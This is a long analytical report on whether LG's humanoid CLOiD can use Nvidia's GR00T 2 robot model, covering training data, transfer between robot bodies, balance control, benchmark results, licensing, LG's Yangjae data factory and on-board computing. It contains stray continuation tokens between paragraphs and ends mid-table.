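The human video would take 46 years to watch nonstop and is about 19 times as much as N1.7 had. The handheld recordings fall between the other two kinds. A person works with a gripper like a robot's, so the recording captures how the gripper moves and closes, but the gripper isn't attached to a robot arm.

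Nvidia has released 100,000 hours of human video for other developers. Antipov's wording suggests these are in addition to the 402,730 hours, but Docca counts them as part of GR00T 2's training data, so the total probably includes them.

Robot recordings are a small share of GR00T 2's training mixture, but their 23,500 hours of teleoperation far exceed the 88 hours Nvidia had of its own for N1, which also used robot data from other sources. Because Nvidia increased both video and robot data, GR00T 2 doesn't show that video can replace robot data. Recording 23,500 hours of teleoperation takes about twelve people working full-time for a year, at 2,000 hours each.

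Video also lacks some of the information needed to handle objects. A firm grip and a loose grip on a panel can look identical, and the fingers often hide the point of contact. 易 lists touch and the control of contact force among the problems that still need a lot of engineering. More video of the same kind is unlikely to solve them. The sensing "skin" that LG Innotek is developing with TDK would provide some of the missing information, but a model can use it only if its training data includes touch.

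### Passing a skill to another body

A skill that one robot has learned doesn't automatically transfer to another. *SkelWAM* (2026) points out that moving a world action model to a different robot changes both what the cameras record and the geometry of the actions. The new robot's arm has a different shape in the images, and the old joint angles put its hand in the wrong place.

Nvidia calls its method for this X-Adapt. Suppose LG wants the bipedal CLOiD to hang up panels and has recordings only of people doing it. From these, the model can learn the order of the steps and what a properly hung panel looks like, but not which command bends CLOiD's elbow by ten degrees. For that it needs recordings of CLOiD moving, which can come from other jobs, such as folding towels. The model then has to combine the task it learned from people with the control it learned from the robot.

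Docca writes that GR00T 2 transfers skills between bodies "without robot demonstrations", which is true only of demonstrations of the new task. The target robot still needs some general movement data, as 易 notes. LG could therefore skip recording CLOiD hanging panels, but it would still have to record CLOiD's general movements.

Nvidia tested the method with two kinds of demonstration. In one experiment, a robot with two five-fingered hands learned to line a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet it, using only people's demonstrations. In the other, a robot arm learned to assemble a toy truck from recordings people made with a handheld gripper. Both robots succeeded in about six out of ten attempts. The funnel experiment is closer to LG's case because CLOiD also has five-fingered hands. The task would be harder for CLOiD if its fingers have fewer separately driven joints, because they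 couldn't reproduce some human finger movements.

Nvidia describes what X-Adapt achieves but not how it works internally. The company planned to publish GR00T 2's weights (its trained parameters), code and adaptation recipes in December 2026, which should let others examine the method.

*SkelWAM* does this by representing every robot as a skeleton in a common space, both in the images the model receives and the movements it predicts. The shared model predicts how the skeleton should move, and a separate decoder for each robot converts this into commands. The researchers trained the model on ten tasks with one robot arm, then moved it to ten other arms without further training or any demonstrations of the tasks on those arms. It succeeded 43.3% of the time on average. This percentage is not comparable with Nvidia's because the test was stricter: X-Adapt can use general data from the target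 robot.

The method could help LG move from wheels to legs. If both versions of CLOiD have similar arms and hands, much of what the wheeled robot learns in Tennessee could carry over to the legged one. But the legged robot's body would sway with each step, moving its cameras and leaving its arms without a steady base.

### What keeps the robot upright

A GR00T model alone does not keep a two-legged robot balanced. Nvidia tested N1 on a real humanoid, Fourier's GR-1, but the tasks were two-handed manipulation, so the results provide little evidence about walking. GR00T 2's human video is also a poor source of data on balance, because first-person recordings rarely show the legs and never show the pressure under the feet.

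Speed is an even bigger obstacle. Nvidia's lighter version for humanoids, GR00T 2 Turbo, has 2 billion parameters and takes about 124 milliseconds per prediction on Unitree's G1 humanoid. That is fast enough to guide a hand to a rack, but a robot can lose its balance in less time.

Engineers often model a standing robot as an upside-down pendulum. Suppose the robot's centre of mass is 0.8 m above the floor, directly over its ankles, and a shove sets it moving forward at 0.3 m per second. In this model, the robot can stop by pressing on the floor 0.3 × √(0.8/9.8) = 0.086 m in front of its ankles. If its feet extend 0.1 m forward, pressing down with the toes is enough. But if the robot does nothing for 124 milliseconds, the point where it needs to press moves to 0.13 m, beyond its toes, and it must step or fall. A controller running 200 times a second could have made about 25 corrections in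 that time.

Engineers therefore put a separate whole-body controller between the model and the joints. On the G1, Turbo predicts the movement and a high-frequency whole-body controller carries it out, according to 易. Such a controller generally uses the desired movement of the hands and body, along with readings from the joint angles and inertial sensors, to work out what every joint should do, including those in the legs. Some controllers use physics equations to calculate, at each step, the joint torques that best produce the desired movement without making the feet slip or overloading a motor. Others are small neural networks that learn to balance through trial and error in simulation.

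The robot holds the panel with its arms, but its legs have to help it balance. When a 60 kg robot holds a 5 kg panel 0.4 m in front of its ankles, it has to shift its own centre of mass back by 3.3 cm (5 × 0.4 ÷ 60). Once it lets go, it has to shift forward again. The GR00T model can leave these shifts to the controller.

For longer jobs, Nvidia adds a reasoning model above GR00T 2. It would split "fill the rack" into a step for each panel, check that each panel is hanging properly and plan a recovery if one falls. GR00T 2 would still produce each reach and grasp, and the controller would handle balance.

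LG has not said whose whole-body controller the bipedal CLOiD will use. Choosing GR00T doesn't determine the controller, which has to suit the robot's own weight, leg length and motors. It also has to work well with the GR00T model that sends it commands. If the model sends the hand 20 cm farther than the robot can safely lean, a bad controller follows the command and the robot falls over with the panel. A good one stops the hand short to keep the robot upright, although the panel then misses the hook.

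## How well GR00T 2 performs, and which model LG could use instead

With five demonstrations of each task, GR00T 2 averaged a 95% success rate on 50 tasks that were new to the robot. That is a strong result, but it is weak evidence of how CLOiD would do in a factory, because none of the hardware that 易 and Antipov name in their accounts of Nvidia's tests is LG's. They name a YAM robot arm, hands made by Sharpa and Unitree's G1 humanoid.

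In 2025, *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T N1* reported that GR00T N1 performed better in simulation than earlier models that learn by copying demonstrations, and that it did two-handed household tasks on two real humanoids.

### What Nvidia tested

The table combines the accounts of Docca, 易 and Antipov. "Not given" marks a detail that none of the three provides.

| Test | Robot | Result | Measure | Attempts |
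|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 tasks, as Nvidia added human video to the training | Not given | From 50% to 70% | Progress | Not given |
| 50 new tasks with no, one and five demonstrations | Not given | 40%, 71%, 95% | Success | Not given |
| Lining and wetting a laboratory funnel, learned from people | Two five-fingered hands | 65% | Success | Not given |
| Assembling a toy truck, learned from handheld-gripper recordings | YAM arm | 60% | Success | Not given |
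| Installing memory modules in server hardware | Sharpa hands | 85% | Success | Not given |
| Assembling a toy truck | Sharpa hands | 65% | Success | Not given |
| Assembling a toy plane, tractor and car with a planning model | Not given | 98%, 97%, 97% | Success | 100 per toy |
| Handing out popcorn | Unitree G1 | 100% | Success | 48 |
| Clearing objects from a table | Unitree G1 | 93% | Success | Not given |

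The test on 50 tasks is the most useful for a manufacturer because it shows how much work it takes to teach the model a new job. GR00T 2 failed in 60% of attempts without demonstrations, 29% after one demonstration and a short round of further training, and 5% with five demonstrations. Docca also reports that, without demonstrations, the model completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once and never completed the other ten. Since its average success rate across all 50 was 40%, it succeeded about half the time on the 40 tasks it could complete.

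The five demonstrations took less than three minutes in total, so they averaged under 36 seconds each. That would be long enough to hang up a panel, but not to empty a washing machine and fold everything in it.

The 72-task result is a progress score, which gives credit for partly finished work. If a task has four steps and the robot always completes exactly three, its progress is 75% and its success rate is zero. The rise from 50% to 70% shows that human video helps, which is what Nvidia set out to test, but it doesn't mean that the robot finished 70% of its tasks.

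Nvidia had found the same trend in EgoScale, the study behind GR00T N1.7. Average task completion rose from 30% with 1,000 hours of human video to 71% with 20,000 hours, according to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field. That is about 9.5 percentage points per doubling of video. Each further gain of that size would require doubling the video again, and the gains must shrink as completion approaches 100%.

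In the toy assembly test, GR00T 2 alone succeeded in 71 to 84 of 100 attempts, depending on the toy. With a reasoning model planning the steps and checking the results, that rose to 97 or 98. Much of the improvement probably comes from retrying. If a robot succeeds 84% of the time, notices every failure and retries once, both attempts fail only 2.6% of the time (0.16 × 0.16). A robot that starts at 71% would need two retries to do as well (0.29³ = 2.4%). Retrying works if the part is still within reach and undamaged, so it helps less when the robot has dropped a panel onto a moving conveyor.

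Without attempt counts, it is hard to tell how reliable the scores of 60%, 65% and 85% are. All three would fit 20 attempts per task, and if the funnel robot succeeded 13 times out of 20, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 85%. Even the perfect popcorn score doesn't establish that the robot is error-free, because a robot that fails one time in 20 would still have a 9% chance of completing 48 attempts without a failure. None of the three accounts defines success for each task, so it is unclear whether an attempt would count if it was very slow, or if the robot dropped a part and picked it up again.

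### What the results predict for LG's robot

LG's robot has different hands from the ones Nvidia tested. The Sharpa hands have 22 degrees of freedom each, while LG has said only that CLOiD's five fingers move independently. The same survey concludes that human video can teach dexterous skills on a large scale under the conditions of the EgoScale study. In that study, Nvidia used a hand that moves much like a human one and added about four hours of robot data and about 50 hours of recordings of people wearing gloves, wrist trackers and wrist cameras positioned like the robot's. LG would probably need similar recordings matched to CLOiD. The method could still work with a simpler hand, since Nvidia also saw large gains on a three-fingered Unitree hand.

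Unfamiliar parts are a second source of error. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested an older version, GR00T N1.6, on a real SO-101, a small, low-cost robot arm. The arm succeeded in 195 of 316 attempts (62%) with new objects of a familiar kind, but in 76 of 193 (39%) with kinds of object it had not been trained on. GR00T 2 should do better than N1.6, but there is no reason to expect it to handle unfamiliar kinds of object as well as familiar ones.

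Newer models from other developers have a similar weakness. In *Targeted Adaptation of World-Action Models via Interaction and Motion Heads* (2026), researchers trained two world action models on four tasks, with 100 demonstrations of each, and ran every task 20 times on a Franka arm. The success rate was 74% to 88%, depending on the model and the training method, but fell to between 50% and 73% when the researchers combined the same objects into new tasks. GR00T 2 scored higher with five demonstrations than these models did with 100, but on different tasks, so the figures don't show which model is better.

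LG could therefore need new demonstrations when it introduces a washing machine with differently shaped panels. If three minutes of recording is enough, that is little work. But the three-minute figure is for a new task on a robot whose body the model has already been trained on, so the first task on CLOiD will take more.

A success rate that looks excellent in a laboratory can be too low for a factory. Suppose CLOiD handles one part every 30 seconds, or 960 in an eight-hour shift. At a 95% success rate it would fail 48 times, or once every ten minutes, and at 97% it would still fail about 29 times. If a worker has to come over after each failure, the robot saves little labour.

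Nvidia can improve on demonstrations for precise work by adding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and is trained to favour what worked. Antipov reports that this raised success on three precise fitting operations to between 88% and 96%. LG would probably need this extra stage for factory jobs, and a success rate near 88% would still be too low.

The G1 is the only robot in the table that certainly had legs. Its results show that GR00T 2 Turbo can direct a humanoid's hands while a separate controller keeps the robot upright. Antipov does not say how much walking the two tasks involved, and the tasks themselves, handing out popcorn and clearing a table, are unlike lifting a metal panel.

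Trials at other companies should be more informative. Foxconn is applying GR00T 2 to server manufacturing, Siemens is evaluating it for industrial uses, and Nexuni is testing it on laundry, according to Docca. Nexuni's work is close to what CLOiD did at CES in January, and Foxconn's is closer to work at the Tennessee plant. Docca gives no success rates for these trials.

### Whether LG can use GR00T 2 yet

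Maldonado (2026), in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre*, reported on 18 November that Nvidia would release GR00T 2's weights in December and had not yet named a licence. In a press release on 1 December, Nvidia again described GR00T 2 as an open model. As of 5 December, there was no confirmation of the weights' release or its terms.

Developers can download an "open" model, but the licence terms determine what they may do with it. When Nvidia released N1.7, its *EARLY ACCESS* announcement described the new commercial licence as removing a barrier for companies that had so far used GR00T only for research and prototypes. If GR00T 2 came with a research licence, LG could experiment with it but would need a separate agreement before selling robots that run it. LG could probably get one, given its memorandum with Nvidia.

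LG could fall back on N1.7, which Nvidia offers under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that lets a company modify and sell the software without paying Nvidia or publishing its changes. N1.7 is a vision-language-action model, so LG would give up the joint prediction of video and movement.

LG has not named a version, so the robot on stage in January could be running either GR00T 2 or N1.7. A public release at the end of December would leave LG only days to adapt GR00T 2 before the presentation. But Foxconn, Siemens and Nexuni got the model before its public release, and LG may have too. If it didn't, N1.7 is the more likely choice.

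### Adapting GR00T or relying on LG's own model

LG plans to use GR00T for the humanoid while it develops its own robot foundation model (RFM). There are no published test results for the RFM to compare with Nvidia's.

The best argument for GR00T is how quickly it can be trained for a task. In Nvidia's test on 50 tasks, GR00T 2 needed only about 30 minutes of further training per task on a single RTX 5090, a graphics card for gaming PCs. Adapting it to CLOiD's body first would take longer. As a rough guide, Google DeepMind (2026) says its competing model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, can adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data. Google offers that model only to early-access partners, so LG couldn't download it as it can N1.7.

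Cost is a weaker argument for GR00T than it seems. Nvidia pretrained GR00T 2 on 436,414 hours of recordings. If LG paid people $30 an hour to record the same amount, the wages would come to about $13 million, a small sum for a group of its size. Cameras, robots, computing and researchers would add a lot, but LG could afford those too. It could also record less by using the 100,000 hours of human video that Nvidia has released, if the terms allow it.

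Time and expertise are harder to get. Nvidia went from GR00T N1 to GR00T 2 in 20 months, with three versions in between. If LG took two years to match GR00T 2, it would probably be several versions behind by then. It would also have to replace Cosmos, the video model GR00T 2 is built on, or build its RFM on Cosmos and still depend on Nvidia for the most expensive part.

The main argument for the RFM is that it would make LG less dependent on Nvidia. Nvidia can put the next version of GR00T under stricter terms or design it around hardware that LG would rather not buy, though it can't easily take back weights that LG has already downloaded under a permissive licence. With its own model, LG could decide when to change the design, for example to add touch data from LG Innotek's sensing skin or to shrink the model to fit a cheaper computer. LG would still depend on Nvidia for the robot's computer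 as long as the robot carries a Jetson Thor.

Control of data doesn't clearly favour either model. Briski (2026), in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, argues that companies can customise open models with their own data and run them on infrastructure they control. LG could therefore adapt GR00T on its own servers without sending Nvidia any video of its factories. However, LG has not disclosed whether Nvidia may use recordings from the joint task force's projects. If Nvidia trained a future open model on them, LG's competitors could download a model with skills that CLOiD had learned in Tennessee.

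Those recordings may be worth more to LG than the model. 易 argues that robotics companies can still build an advantage over Nvidia and the general AI developers if they have data from their own sites, experience adapting models to hardware, and robots in use at real customers. LG has factories where it can collect such data and makes its own actuators, but it has no comparable advantage in designing neural networks.

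Using GR00T now while developing the RFM is therefore a sensible plan, if LG stores the original camera images, joint angles and forces from every job and secures the rights to them in its contracts with Nvidia. LG could then train either model on the original recordings. Data already converted into GR00T's format may lack details that the RFM could use.

LG will eventually have to compare the two models on the same robot, with more attempts than most published tests use. To distinguish reliably between success rates of 90% and 95%, LG would need to run each model about 430 times. At 30 seconds per attempt, that would take under four hours per model for one task. If the RFM keeps performing worse, LG would do better to spend the money on data and adaptation.

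### General-purpose models as robot controllers

LG could also use a general-purpose AI model, an option that barely existed when it began working on CLOiD. These models can now control robots, although developers build them mainly for tasks such as programming and answering questions. According to 易, Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, joked while presenting GR00T 2 that winter was coming for robotics researchers because of models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, then announced that GR00T 2 had brought summer.

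A general-purpose model can do this without any training on robot movements. In *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026), researchers told a vision-language model how the directions in its instructions correspond to the robot hand's movements. The model then wrote each action as plain text: how far to move the hand, how far to turn it, whether to open or close the gripper, and whether the task was finished. To pick up a cucumber, for example, it might move the hand 5 cm down, turn it 20 degrees and close the gripper. Ordinary control software can convert this text into joint angles.

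The results are already good in simulation:

- On RoboLab-120, GPT-6 Astra completed 74.8% of tasks in a study that Nvidia published in October. It used an agent framework, software that lets a model call tools and work through a task in steps, and beat several specialised robot models.
- On RoboDojo, a set of 42 tasks for two-armed robots, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% in the company's own tests. The previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 27.6% and GPT-6 Astra 29.8%.

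These figures come from 易. GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ so much that the choice of tasks and the software around the model must matter a great deal. Docca reports that GR00T 2 ranks in the top three on both benchmarks, but only among vision-language-action and world action models, so the ranking doesn't show whether GR00T 2 beats the best general-purpose models.

Anthropic also showed Fable 5.2 controlling a real robot that manipulated a Rubik's cube, unscrewed bottle caps and painted, but did not give success rates for these tasks. A real robot is harder to control this way because a production line doesn't pause while the model works out an action, as a simulator can. GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds on average to work out an action on RoboLab-120, about 150 times as long as GR00T 2 Turbo takes for a prediction. At that speed, Astra would work out about two actions in the time a person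 needs to demonstrate one of Nvidia's 50 tasks.

General-purpose models are therefore better suited to the planning level, where a decision every few seconds is often enough. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 is one such planner. It plans tasks lasting several minutes, and developers can already use it through Google's AI Studio.

Using an outside company's planner would again raise concerns about data and dependence for LG. The most capable general-purpose models run in their developers' data centres, so a CLOiD that relied on one would have to send images from a customer's home or factory to another company. The developer could also raise the price or withdraw the model. LG could limit the risk by keeping the planner replaceable. A planner is easier to replace than GR00T because it can give instructions in ordinary language and needs no information about CLOiD's joints. This would also let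 LG switch planners as they improve. Fable's RoboDojo score more than doubled from one version to the next, so the best planner in January may not be the best one when LG has a robot to sell.

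## Collecting the data that trains the robot

Whichever model LG puts in the humanoid, it needs recordings of its own robot at work, and none existed before LG built CLOiD. Language models were easier to train at first because the internet already had plenty of text, and each sentence provides both the input (the earlier words) and the correct answer (the next word). The Korea Herald points out that a robot can't get the experience of gripping a cup or opening a door from the internet in the same way. Someone has to make a robot perform the movement and record the images, joint angles and commands together.

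LG also wants to use decades of data from its factories and warehouses, including the know-how of skilled workers, according to *엔비디아 매디슨 황, LG '로봇 훈련소' 찾았다…클로이드 12년치 데이터 학습* (권, 2026). These records can show engineers which parts arrive in which order and where mistakes happen. But a production log contains no arm movements, so it can't replace recordings of a robot.

Many hours of training data don't guarantee a capable robot either. In January, LG Electronics said it had trained CLOiD's models on "tens of thousands of hours" of household task data, yet some observers at CES found the robot too slow. Lyu's proposed solution was more large-scale training.

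### What each kind of data costs

Teleoperation gives the most direct training data, but it occupies both a person and a robot. If the operator earns $30 an hour and resets and failed attempts take up half the shift, an hour of usable data costs $60 in wages, not counting the robot. Human video is cheaper because workers can wear a camera while doing their normal jobs.

Most of the work in simulation goes into building the virtual scene, and generating demonstrations after that takes little extra effort. For GR00T N1, Nvidia produced 780,000 simulated demonstrations in 11 hours, equivalent to 6,500 hours of human demonstrations.

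Generated video can cost more than teleoperation. The GR00T N1 paper reports that one graphics processor takes about two minutes to generate each second of video, or 120 hours for an hour of video. At $1 per processor-hour, that comes to $120, twice the cost of teleoperation. Newer models and chips have probably lowered the cost since 2025.

| Kind of data | Rough cost per usable hour | Robot commands | Main weakness |
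|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | $60 plus the robot | Recorded | Takes one operator per robot |
| Human video | Up to $30 | None | Forces and robot joint angles are missing |
| Simulation | Very low once the scene exists | Recorded | Contact is only approximate |
| Generated video | $120 at early-2025 speed | Estimated by another network | Objects can move in impossible ways |

The categories also overlap. Docca describes a new Nvidia workflow that turns human video into simulated robot demonstrations. This adds the commands missing from the video but also introduces simulation errors.

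### The data factory in Yangjae

LG's main site for collecting this data is a converted research building on its Yangjae campus in southern Seoul. In August, LG Electronics (2026) said the building covered 10,000 square metres on four floors, one of them underground, and would house several hundred robots by the end of the year. Earlier reports gave the area as 33,000 square metres, which *LG Electronics to Build 'Cloid Learning Factory' in Yangjae* (Song, 2026) gave as "about 10,000 pyeong". A pyeong is a Korean unit equal to 3.3 square metres, so someone probably confused the two units.

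The building contains several practice areas:

- In a replica home, CLOiD practises cleaning.
- In a mock-up of the Tennessee washing-machine plant, CLOiDs move, stack and assemble parts.
- Robots also work with LG CNS's logistics equipment.
- LG Innotek has a space for training robotic hands.

LG has set aside other areas for checking and refining the recordings. The mock-up lets operators record without stopping a real production line, and they can stage rare problems such as a bent panel or an upside-down part.

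The Korea Herald reports that Korean media put the investment at more than 400 billion won ($263 million) through 2030, but an LG official told the newspaper that the figure was not final.

The site is open, but full operation has not been confirmed. It was partly running in early November, according to *LG전자, '로봇 두뇌' 키우는 데이터팩토리 본격 가동⋯내년 50만시간 확보* (황, 2026), and LG's finance chief had promised full operation during the fourth quarter. On 3 December, Lyu and South Korea's industry minister attended an opening ceremony there for a programme that gives start-ups and universities access to the site. *로봇 상용화 지원사격"…LG전자 6만시간 개방·정부 전주기 전략 시동* (안, 2026) reports that the partners will jointly produce 60,000 hours of movement data and release it free of charge.

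According to *韓國攜手 LG 電子建資料工廠 拚 2030 年產出 6 萬小時機器人動作數據* (吳, 2026), South Korea and LG Electronics aim to produce 60,000 hours of robot motion data by 2030, covering 30 standard processes in nine industries. That is an average of 2,000 hours per process. Members of the robotics section of M.AX, a Korean industry alliance, will have free access to the data. The government also plans ten more data factories for particular industries, starting in 2027, and wants to collect data from about 1,700 robots in public service.

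The government does not expect to settle its standards for robot datasets and their quality until March 2027. By then LG should have collected its first 100,000 hours of data, so it may have to convert or recheck some of that data before sharing it.

Sharing the building helps LG's competitors, but it could also give LG more varied data. *LG전자 양재 데이터팩토리, 산-학-연에 개방한다* (류, 2026) reports that the site will collect recordings from humanoids made by other Korean companies. LG is considering later selling data and building data factories for customers, although 황 says improving its own robots comes first.

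### One task through the loop

On 25 November, the head of LG's production engineering institute described a robot that hangs washing-machine top panels on the moving hooks of a paint line. 권 reports that the robot runs LG's RFM and learned the job from a person who operated it repeatedly. It may not have been a CLOiD, but the job illustrates how the data factory is meant to work. LG has named its tools but hasn't published its procedure, so some details here are based on how engineers typically use such tools.

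First, an operator guides the robot's hands from the panel to the hook while software records the images, joint angles and commands. These recordings have to be synchronized. If the hook moves at 10 cm per second and the images lag 50 milliseconds behind the joint readings, the hook will appear 5 mm from its real position.

People and software then remove the bad recordings. Hesitation is harder to spot than a dropped panel, and a model that learns by copying will learn to hesitate too.

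LG then uses Nvidia's tools to multiply the good recordings. Nvidia's simulator, Isaac Sim, calculates how objects move and what the robot's cameras would see. LG can turn a filmed workspace into a 3D copy in about an hour, according to 권. Suppose LG starts with 100 demonstrations of 30 seconds each, or 50 minutes. For each one, the software moves the virtual hook to 50 positions, adjusts the arm's path and replays the movement. If the panel ends up on the hook in 30 of every 50 replays, LG has 3,000 simulated demonstrations, or 25 hours.

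Nvidia's Cosmos models can then produce ten versions of each demonstration with different lighting, colours and backgrounds, which brings the total to 250 hours. This helps the robot recognise the hook in dim light, but the arm moves the same way in all ten versions, so the model learns nothing new about hanging panels.

Isaac Lab lets thousands of simulated robots practise in parallel, so a model can learn by trial and error instead of copying. Docca reports that in a test of dexterous handling, version 3.0 with the Newton physics engine trained up to 2.5 times as fast as version 2.3 with an older engine. Newton can also simulate cloth and cables, which matters for a robot that has to fold towels or connect a washing machine's wiring.

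LG then trains the RFM on the mixture. Engineers often give recorded data extra weight at this stage, because 50 minutes of real work would otherwise have little effect alongside 250 hours of synthetic data. They test the model in the 3D copy first, then on a robot in the mock-up.

Operators record more of the situations in which the robot fails. If it mostly misses when the hook is swinging, they record more examples with swinging hooks. They can also take over during a failing attempt to record how to recover. LG calls this cycle a "data flywheel". Its production engineers aim to get a robot doing a new job within a week, compared with months for older automation projects, so each round would have to be short.

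### Where PhysicalWorks fits

Shin (2026) reported in July, in *LG CNS to Provide 'Robot Data Factory' to LGELECTRONICS*, that LG CNS is building the data factory for LG Electronics. The two parts of LG CNS's PhysicalWorks platform are Forge, which handles data collection, training and testing, and Baton, which coordinates robots once they are at work.

Forge would manage the panel recordings from start to finish. LG CNS says Forge combines data from human work, simulation and real sites. ITA, Italy's trade agency, reports that it also automates part of the data refinement. Huang wrote in June that LG CNS was integrating Isaac, Cosmos and GR00T into PhysicalWorks. Nvidia's software therefore does the simulation, and PhysicalWorks organises the work around it.

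LG CNS has shown robots working together without remote control, but they were slow. A handoff between two robots standing two to three metres apart took about 90 seconds, according to The Investor. A company representative said more training in the field would make them faster. LG could test that by timing the same handoff after each round of training.

### Testing the 100,000-hour target

LG expects to have 100,000 hours of training data by the end of 2026, which it equates to about 12 years (more precisely, 11.4 years of round-the-clock recording). The total combines hours that robots record at Yangjae with synthetic hours from Cosmos, and LG has not said how many come from each.

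How much data the robots could record themselves depends partly on their number and the usable hours each can record. Unnamed sources told The Korea Herald that LG wanted 300 robots by the end of the year. There are about 95 working days between 18 August, when LG announced the target, and 31 December. Usable hours exclude resets, charging, repairs and discarded attempts.

| Average number of robots | Usable hours per robot per day | Recorded hours by 31 December |
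|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 | 171,000 |
| 300 | 3.5 | 100,000 |
| 300 | 2 | 57,000 |
| 200 | 4 | 76,000 |
| 200 | 2 | 38,000 |
| 100 | 2 | 19,000 |

LG's goal was to have 300 robots by the end of the year. If it had all 300 from the first day, each would need to record only 3.5 usable hours a day to reach the target without synthetic data. If it started with 100 and added the rest at a steady rate, the average would be 200, and each would need 5.3 usable hours. A few tens of thousands of recorded hours looks more realistic.

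Recordings could also be a very small part of the dataset. In the panel example, 50 minutes of recording became 250 hours of synthetic data. At that ratio, a 100,000-hour dataset would need about 330 hours of recordings. At the speed Nvidia reported for GR00T N1, simulating all 100,000 hours would take about a week.

LG can therefore almost certainly reach 100,000 hours, but doing so would prove very little. The number of recorded hours and the variety of tasks and objects they cover would be more informative. If all 100,000 hours came from teleoperation, they would be more than four times the robot data in GR00T 2's pretraining mixture.

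If people operate the robots, 200 robots need 200 operators at a time. Robots that repeat a job on their own need far fewer people, but the data from their successful attempts mostly covers what the model can already do. Their failures are more useful if someone works out what went wrong.

LG plans to reach a cumulative total of about 500,000 hours of data in 2027, according to 황. Recording the additional 400,000 hours with 300 robots would take 5.3 usable hours per robot on each of 250 working days. That is possible, but LG will probably rely heavily on synthetic data.

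### Why more hours may not help

Repetitive data is the most obvious risk in a building where hundreds of robots practise similar jobs. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) found that robots coped better with new surroundings as the training data covered more places and objects. Beyond a certain point, more demonstrations with the same places and objects added little. With well-chosen variety, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for robots to reach about 90% success on two tasks in new environments with new objects.

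For a household robot, an hour in each of 100 kitchens should therefore be more useful than 100 hours in the replica home at Yangjae. LG does plan more variety for industrial work. 류 reports that the site will recreate workplaces from nine industries, including food, textiles and shipbuilding, and focus on six processes they share.

Simulation can vary a scene much more easily, but it can get contact and friction wrong. Suppose a robot hand pinches a 5 kg panel. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the hand has to press with 49 newtons on each side to keep the panel from slipping. If the real panel is oily and the coefficient is only 0.3, it needs 82 newtons. A robot that learned in simulation to press with 60 newtons would drop the panel. Engineers can train with many friction values, but the robot may then learn to grip every panel hard enough for the slipperiest one and dent the thin metal.

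Wei, Agarwal, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of differences between simulation and reality in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing from Pixels*. They trained robots to push an object across a table, using both real and simulated demonstrations, and ran more than 800 trials on real hardware. Simulated data helped a lot when real data was scarce. The gains levelled off as they added more simulated data, but at a higher level of performance when they had more real data. Their results suggest that accurate physics matters more than realistic images for pushing tasks. LG should therefore be careful about spending on better-looking simulations, at least for jobs where the robot pushes or slides parts.

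Generated video has no physics engine to stop a panel from passing through a hook. A clip can look convincing while showing a movement that no robot could make, and the network that estimates the robot's commands will still produce commands for it. For GR00T N1, Nvidia expanded 88 hours of its own teleoperation into 827 hours of generated video and used another AI model to filter out clips that didn't follow the instruction. This kind of filter won't catch every error, because a clip can follow the instruction and still show impossible physics. Generated video still helped in a separate test on a real humanoid, where adding it raised the average success rate by about six percentage points.

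Recordings also depend on the body of the robot that made them, which is a particular problem for LG. The CLOiDs at Yangjae have wheels, while the robot due in January has legs and may come in three sizes. If one version's arm is 10% longer than a 0.6-metre original, the same joint angles put its outstretched hand about 6 cm too far away. Even the method in *SkelWAM*, designed for transfer between robot bodies, failed in most attempts on new arms.

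LG can reduce the problem by giving both versions the same arms, hands and camera positions. It can also store the path of the hand relative to each object, so that software can calculate new joint angles for a different arm. Neither measure helps with walking, because the wheeled robots produce no data about legs. LG will probably have to do much of the training for walking in simulation, where a robot can fall thousands of times without being damaged.

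## Running the model on board and keeping people safe

A walking CLOiD has to carry its own computer and power it from its own battery. LG chose Jetson Thor, Nvidia's family of computer modules for robots. The strongest module, the T5000, has 128 gigabytes of memory and performs up to 2,070 trillion operations a second within a limit of 130 watts, as Maheshwari reports in *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (2025). That rate is a peak for four-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values, so it applies only to the parts of a model that tolerate such coarse rounding.

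CNX Software's *$3499 NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit features 2070 TOPS Jetson T5000* (2025) gives the T5000 module's power range as 40 to 130 watts. At 130 watts, it would use almost a third of the 400 watts assumed earlier for the whole robot. The smaller T4000 module draws 40 to 75 watts, and NVIDIA lists it with half the memory and 1,200 trillion operations a second. LG has not said which module its humanoid uses.

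The computing rate matters less than it seems, because the computer also has to read the model from memory. Both modules read 273 gigabytes a second. A model with 3 billion parameters, the size of GR00T N1.7, takes up 6 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so reading it once takes 22 milliseconds. At four bits per parameter, it takes 5.5 milliseconds. Another module, the T3000, has a quarter of the T5000's memory and less than half its computing rate, but 智东西's *英伟达推出全新Jetson Thor计算机，搭配智能体技能，大幅压缩机器人内存使用量* (2026) reports that it can match the T5000 at running vision-language-action models. This is probably because it reads its memory just as fast. The T3000 also needs about half the power. It is due in the first quarter of 2027, which is probably too late for the robot on stage in January, but a later product could use it.

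### Why balance can't depend on a distant server

A data centre has far faster computers than any robot can carry, but signals take time to travel there and back. A balance controller that runs 200 times a second has 5 milliseconds for each correction. Light in a glass fibre covers about 1,000 km in that time, so the server could be at most 500 km away, even if the calculation and the Wi-Fi took no time.

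Interruptions are worse than delay, and most people's home Wi-Fi drops out for a second now and then. The robot in the earlier balance example has feet that extend 10 cm in front of its ankles. If its weight is 1 cm too far forward when the connection drops, and nothing corrects it, the error grows to about 17 cm within a second, and by then the robot is falling.

Planning can still happen off the robot, because NVIDIA accepts longer processing times for high-level reasoning than for real-time control. The robot can stand and wait for its next instruction as long as the software that keeps it upright runs on board.

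### The time budget

The table shows how far a hand moving at 0.5 metres a second travels during each calculation. The times for GR00T N1.7 come from Jetson AI Lab's developer tutorial *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*, and the times for GR00T 2 Turbo and GPT-6 Astra come from 易.

| Calculation | Time | Hand travel | Hardware |
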